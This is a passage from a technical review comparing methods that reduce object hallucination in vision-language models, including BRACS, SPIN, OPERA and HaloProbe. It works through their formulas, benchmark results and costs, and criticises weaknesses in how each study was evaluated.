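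The image keys stay fixed while the model writes, and the query is a linear function of the hidden state. Adding θ therefore changes the score from h to h + g·θ, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Any part of θ at right angles to g would make the vector longer without raising the score, so the shortest solution is a multiple of g, θ = λg. Setting h + λ‖g‖² equal to τ gives λ, and the full formula is

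$$\theta=\frac{\max(0,\;\tau-h)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Suppose the attention score is −5.8, the threshold is −5 and the squared length of the gradient is 4. The shortfall is 0.8, so the correction is 0.8/4 = 0.2 times the gradient. Since the gradient has length 2, the correction has length 0.4. With a score of −5.2 the correction would have length 0.1, and with −4.9 there would be no correction.

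The derivation leaves out the rescaling that LLaVA's layers apply to a hidden state before computing the query, so it is exact only for the rescaled state. The correction is the smallest possible change to the hidden state, but even a small change can alter the next word. The image's share of attention also depends on the text tokens' scores, which the correction may raise or lower. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that BRACS doesn't control which part of the image the model attends to. In one of their examples, the caption places a computer mouse on the wrong side of the keyboard.

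With greedy decoding on 500 images, BRACS lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-s from 47.8% to 40.0% and its CHAIR-i from 13.0% to 10.9%. Object recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. The paper does not give caption lengths. By the length formula used for VTI, captions would have to be about 21% shorter to explain the whole drop in CHAIR-s, which seems unlikely given that recall hardly changed.

### How selective BRACS is

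BRACS intervenes much more often than its description suggests. On 500 questions from POPE's adversarial split, it corrected an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers it monitors. The figure for captions is unknown.

As evidence that restraint helps, Jana and colleagues point to 28 POPE questions on which BRACS kept a correct "yes" that at least one rival method changed to "no". But they searched only for cases in which BRACS had kept the right answer, so the count excludes any answers that BRACS itself made wrong. The 28 cases are also less than 1% of the 3,000 questions.

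Another BRACS experiment raises doubts about why the method works. Correcting the hidden state changes the token's query, key and value, and later tokens use that key and value. When the researchers corrected only the query, CHAIR-s fell from 47.4% to 45.6%, whereas the full correction lowered it to 39.6%. The attention score that BRACS monitors depends only on the query. If both versions raised that score equally, most of the benefit must come from other effects of changing the hidden state, not from the current token attending more to the image.

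BRACS could still make captions repetitive. Like PAI, it pushes the model towards the image, and PAI's repetition seems to come from disturbed attention. Jana and colleagues used a repetition score to criticize PAI's bathroom caption but did not report that score for their own method, BRACS.

### BRACS against SPIN

The closest comparison is with SPIN, which Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*. At every token, SPIN ranks the attention heads in each layer by their total attention to the image. It keeps the top k and multiplies the output of the others by a suppression factor at or near zero. The selection changes from token to token, but the number of suppressed heads is fixed, so SPIN intervenes even when every head is attending closely to the image.

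Jana and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen-VL-Chat with greedy decoding. The last column gives the score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open-ended questions about images. GPT-4o grades the answers.

| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Object recall | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.6% | 12.5% | 75.6% | 65.5 |
| SPIN | 31.0% | 8.7% | 72.4% | 50.5 |
| BRACS | 40.8% | 11.2% | 77.4% | 62.8 |

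SPIN had about ten fewer captions with a false object per hundred than BRACS, but it missed five more of every hundred real objects. The better choice depends on how much each kind of error matters. If precision is one minus CHAIR-i, F1 is 82.7% for BRACS and 80.8% for SPIN. With β at 0.5, which favours precision, the F-score is 86.3% for BRACS and 86.8% for SPIN. A user who has to act on every object in a caption might therefore prefer SPIN. For general use, SPIN's 15-point drop on LLaVA-Bench is a strong reason to prefer BRACS, at least with these settings.

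Jana and colleagues ran SPIN with 20% of the heads suppressed in all 32 layers, using a factor of 0.1. Sarkar and colleagues used those values for LLaVA on POPE, but for Qwen-VL's captions they suppressed 30% of the heads in the first 20 layers, with a factor of 0.08. CHAIR-s then fell from 46.2% to 29.6%, and object F1 rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, which implies that recall stayed about the same. With its intended settings, SPIN may therefore reduce hallucination in Qwen-VL's captions much more than BRACS does, without missing more objects.

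The choice of settings affects the LLaVA comparison even more. SPIN's CHAIR-s was 43.2% in the BRACS paper but 26.4% in SPIN's own paper. An independent rerun supports the lower figure. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 29.0% for SPIN on LLaVA and 33.7% on Qwen-VL. Yang, Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had no reason to make SPIN look better than it was.

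BRACS does not clearly protect open-ended answers either. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 58.2 to 54.8, slightly below SPIN's 55.8.

### Captions that grew to 321 tokens

SPIN provides one of the clearest examples of CHAIR overlooking repetition. Sarkar and colleagues noticed that it sometimes made MiniGPT-4 repeat itself, and they tried the repetition penalty described in the section on DoLa:

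| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 for objects | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.4% | 11.1% | 70.6% | 84.1 |
| SPIN | 19.6% | 6.8% | 68.2% | 321.3 |
| SPIN with a penalty of 1.05 | 19.2% | 7.7% | 68.9% | 100.1 |
| SPIN with a penalty of 1.1 | 19.2% | 7.8% | 67.5% | 42.9 |

The captions became almost four times as long, yet CHAIR-s and F1 were nearly the same as in the versions with a penalty. CHAIR-i was lowest for the most repetitive captions, as one would expect if the model kept naming the same real objects. The pattern recurred with another set of heads, where adding a penalty of 1.1 cut the average caption length from 271.6 to 43.0 tokens and CHAIR-s from 21.0% to 17.4%, but raised CHAIR-i from 6.2% to 8.3%. Sarkar and colleagues report that SPIN reduced MiniGPT-4's CHAIR-i by a factor of 1.8, a figure that comes from the version averaging 271.6 tokens.

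They recommend a penalty of 1.1 and say that it does not compromise quality, but it makes the captions half as long as the unmodified ones. A penalty of 1.05 gives a more normal average length and a higher F1, though an average of 100 tokens could still include a few captions with long repetitive loops.

Suppressing heads can also shorten captions. When Yang and colleagues turned off the 15% of heads in each LLaVA layer that attended least to the image, hallucination fell, but so did caption length and F1. Turning off the heads that attended most roughly doubled hallucination. The side effect on length therefore varies with the model, and a check on LLaVA would not have revealed MiniGPT-4's loops. Sarkar and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate captions for accuracy and detail, but not repetition. The captions came from two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and from Qwen-VL, and none came from MiniGPT-4. LLaVA-1.5-7B's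 accuracy score rose from 6.50 to 7.19 out of 10, while its detail score fell from 6.83 to 6.12.

### OPERA penalizes reliance on a few tokens

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) based *OPERA* on a pattern in the attention weights. Certain tokens, often a full stop or a quotation mark, receive strong attention from all the tokens that follow. Huang and colleagues call such a token a summary token and suggest that it gathers information from the earlier text. A single token cannot hold all the detail of the image, so a model that relies on it may add likely details that the image doesn't show, such as cars after mentioning a road.

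In OPERA's examples, hallucinations often began within ten tokens of such a pattern, and text that came after more summary tokens had higher CHAIR scores. But summary tokens accumulate as a caption grows, and later text contains more hallucinations anyway, so the comparison doesn't show whether the higher scores come from the summary tokens or from the text's later position.

OPERA uses beam search and keeps five partial texts. For each possible continuation, it takes the attention weights among the most recently written tokens, ignoring the prompt and image. It scales each weight by 50 and, for each earlier token, multiplies together the scaled weights that later tokens give it. The largest product is the penalty φ, which is therefore high when later tokens steadily attend to the same earlier token. If three later tokens attend to a full stop with weights of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, the scaled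 weights are 2, 2.5 and 1.5, and their product is 7.5. Three weights of 0.01 would give 0.125.

The penalty lowers the logit z of the candidate token x:

$$z'(x)=z(x)-\alpha\,\varphi(x)$$

With α at 1, the search is less likely to keep candidates that continue the pattern. But the pattern becomes visible only after several tokens, and by then every partial text may contain the hallucination, so OPERA can also roll back. It records which earlier token had the largest product at each recent step. If the same token comes up at least 15 times, OPERA returns to that token, excludes its previous continuation and picks another. After five rollbacks to the same place, it goes back one token further.

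On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA's penalty alone lowered CHAIR-s from 48.8% with beam search to 45.2%, and adding the rollback lowered it to 44.6%. That was only 0.4 points better than greedy decoding, which scored 45.0%. The gap was wider when captions were limited to 64 tokens, with OPERA at 14.2% and greedy decoding at 20.6%. OPERA also helped Shikra much more, lowering CHAIR-s from 50.4% with beam search to 36.2%.

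### The claim to cure repetition

Huang and colleagues state that OPERA "can well handle" endless repetition. They observed that summary tokens appear at regular intervals in a repeated sentence, so OPERA can roll back to one of them and choose a different token, such as EOS. This is a plausible way to escape a loop, but a short repeated sentence might produce a new summary token before any one of them has come up 15 times, and then the rollback would not start. They give selected examples as evidence and do not report how many loops OPERA prevented or failed to prevent.

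A wider test of text quality used captions of 1,000 images. GPT-4 gave OPERA an average fluency score of 8.93 out of 10, compared with 8.95 for beam search and 9.01 for greedy decoding. OPERA's perplexity under GPT-2 was 11.67, close to the 11.11 for beam search. These results suggest that OPERA did little general harm to text quality. However, a few loops could go unnoticed in the averages, which also don't show whether OPERA removed any loops that beam search had produced.

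Later tests do not settle the question. Sarkar and colleagues reran OPERA on POPE, where it raised accuracy from 83.58% to 83.67%. POPE's answers are too short for loops and, as Huang and colleagues recognize, give the attention pattern little time to develop. In the SAFE study, OPERA's answers on MMHal-Bench had more than four times the perplexity of beam search answers under one scoring model. This casts doubt on the claim that OPERA always preserves text quality, but it is not evidence of loops, which usually lower perplexity.

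### HaloProbe's detector

HaloProbe separates finding a hallucination from removing it. Its detector uses two small neural networks to estimate the probability that each object mention is correct. Zohrabi and colleagues used two because false objects tend to appear late and only once, so a single network could rely on position and repetition as easy clues and learn little from the model's internal signals.

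The main network receives 4,102 numbers for LLaVA-1.5. Nearly all describe attention to the image, recorded for each of the 1,024 heads when the model writes the object and again at the next token. The rest cover the model's confidence, the object's position and whether the caption has already mentioned it. During training, the researchers balance the examples so that correct and false objects are equally common at each position and repetition count. Position and repetition count then no longer predict the answer by themselves, so the network has to use the internal signals.

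A second network sees only position and repetition and learns from the natural, unbalanced data. If f is the main network's estimate that the object is real and g is the second network's, Bayes' rule combines them as

$$p(\text{real})=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals are unfavourable, with f at 0.3. An early object with g at 0.9 scores 0.79, and the detector accepts it. A late object with g at 0.6 scores 0.39, and the detector flags it.

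On LLaVA-1.5, the detector classified 90.0% of object mentions correctly, only modestly better than the roughly 84% it would get by labeling every mention real. The published precision and recall imply that it caught roughly 60% of the false mentions, and that about a quarter of the mentions it flagged were real.

The detector is less accurate when objects appear at unusual positions in a caption. Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on false objects between tokens 10 and 30 and real objects between tokens 110 and 130. Its two-part design averaged 62.3% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. At that accuracy, false objects early in a caption could still remain, and real ones near the end could be removed.

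### Choosing among candidates or editing the caption

For selection during writing, the model samples five continuations of 20 tokens. HaloProbe scores each one, keeps the one with the lowest score and repeats the process. If n is the number of mentions that the detector labels false or real, and s is the sum of its confidence in those labels, the score is

$$S=(n_{\text{false}}+s_{\text{false}})-0.1\,(n_{\text{real}}+s_{\text{real}})$$

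Without the confidence terms, a continuation with one false and four real mentions scores 0.6, and one with no false and two real mentions scores −0.2. The lower-scoring continuation is selected. It takes about ten real mentions to offset one false mention.

The formula counts every mention of an object, so naming the same dog again improves the score. The detector has also learned to associate repetition with real objects. Selection could therefore favour repetition even though every candidate comes from the unmodified model. One caption that Zohrabi and colleagues present as a success mentions handbags four times and a police officer twice. A single caption can't show a trend, but it would be easy to test for one by counting repeated objects in captions produced with and without selection.

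For editing, the model first writes the whole caption. The program then puts a dollar sign before each object that the detector classifies as false, and GPT-5 removes the marked objects. The instructions tell GPT-5 to add nothing and to change nothing else except for small corrections needed for grammar.

Both approaches worked on two newer models. In the table, the unmodified results for selection come from ordinary beam search.

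| Model and approach | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, editing after greedy decoding | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, selection | 25.8% → 15.6% | 7.9% → 4.9% | 74.9% → 75.2% |
| InternVL3.5, editing after greedy decoding | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5% → 75.7% |
| InternVL3.5, selection | 34.6% → 15.0% | 9.5% → 5.2% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

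Editing also lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 51.6% to 17.6%. Its F1 stayed at about 75% even though its captions contained far fewer false objects, which implies that recall fell from about 67% to 62%. On InternVL3.5, recall hardly changed.

These reductions are large, but the test favours the detector. The detector was trained on labels that the CHAIR program produced for other MSCOCO images, so it learned to find the same errors that the test counts. The results are weaker evidence of how well it works on objects outside CHAIR's 80 categories or on other kinds of photographs.

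It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from detecting false objects and how much from deleting late ones. Editing lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-s to 17.6% with the full detector and to 20.0% without the attention features, but only to 37.4% without position and repetition. A detector that relied mainly on position would have partly the same effect as cutting off the end of each caption. The experiment includes no F1 or recall for these versions, so it is unknown how many real objects each one removed.

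### Fluency after editing

Zohrabi and colleagues say that HaloProbe preserves fluency, but their evidence is six LLaVA-1.5 examples, three for editing and three for selection. They compare repetition in unmodified captions and captions from an attention intervention, but do not measure it in captions from HaloProbe.

The edited examples are grammatical, as expected, since GPT-5 writes much better than LLaVA, but they are less detailed. A caption about three laptops on a kitchen counter shrinks from five sentences to two. In another caption, the program removes a list of objects around a cake but leaves "There are several other items on the table", which tells the reader almost nothing. The last sentence of that caption then reads, "It appears inviting for a celebration."

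Editing is unlikely to introduce loops, because the model has already finished writing the caption. But it may leave existing loops in place, since GPT-5 is instructed to leave unmarked text unchanged. A fair test would have readers rate the original and edited captions without knowing which was which. It should also include captions that GPT-5 edited with random objects marked, to separate the detector's contribution from the editor's.

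### Cost and the quality of the signal

| Method | Extra work while writing | What users must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| BRACS | About 25% more time per token than greedy decoding | A threshold and a range of layers for each model |
| OPERA | Beam search, plus rewriting after each rollback | No training, but several settings |
| HaloProbe, selection | Five candidates at every stage | A detector trained on labelled captions |
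| HaloProbe, editing | No extra candidates, but a call to another language model | The same detector |

BRACS has the smallest measured slowdown, running at 80% of the speed of greedy decoding in a test of 30 captions, each with 50 new tokens. All three methods need access to the model's attention weights or hidden states, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use them.

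A poor signal affects each method differently. BRACS changes the model directly, so a badly chosen threshold can make its answers worse. Raising the threshold from −5 to −4 lowered LLaVA's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 83.7% to 81.2%, below the unmodified model's 83.6%. Jana and colleagues chose the settings on these same questions. The threshold also relies on average attention to the image, which Zohrabi and colleagues found to be a poor guide once they compared objects at the same position. They used attention weights for the 20 most attended image patches, while BRACS uses raw scores for all patches, so their result suggests that BRACS's signal may be unreliable but doesn't show it directly.

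If OPERA reacts to a summary token that caused no hallucination, it discards a continuation that may have been good, but the replacement still comes from the model's own leading candidates. HaloProbe's selection also tolerates a weaker detector. Without the position and repetition features, its CHAIR-s on LLaVA rose only from 25.2% to 29.2%. Editing depends much more on the detector, because there is no alternative text to choose from. Every false object the detector misses stays in the caption, and GPT-5 works only from the marked text, so it cannot check whether a flagged object is real.
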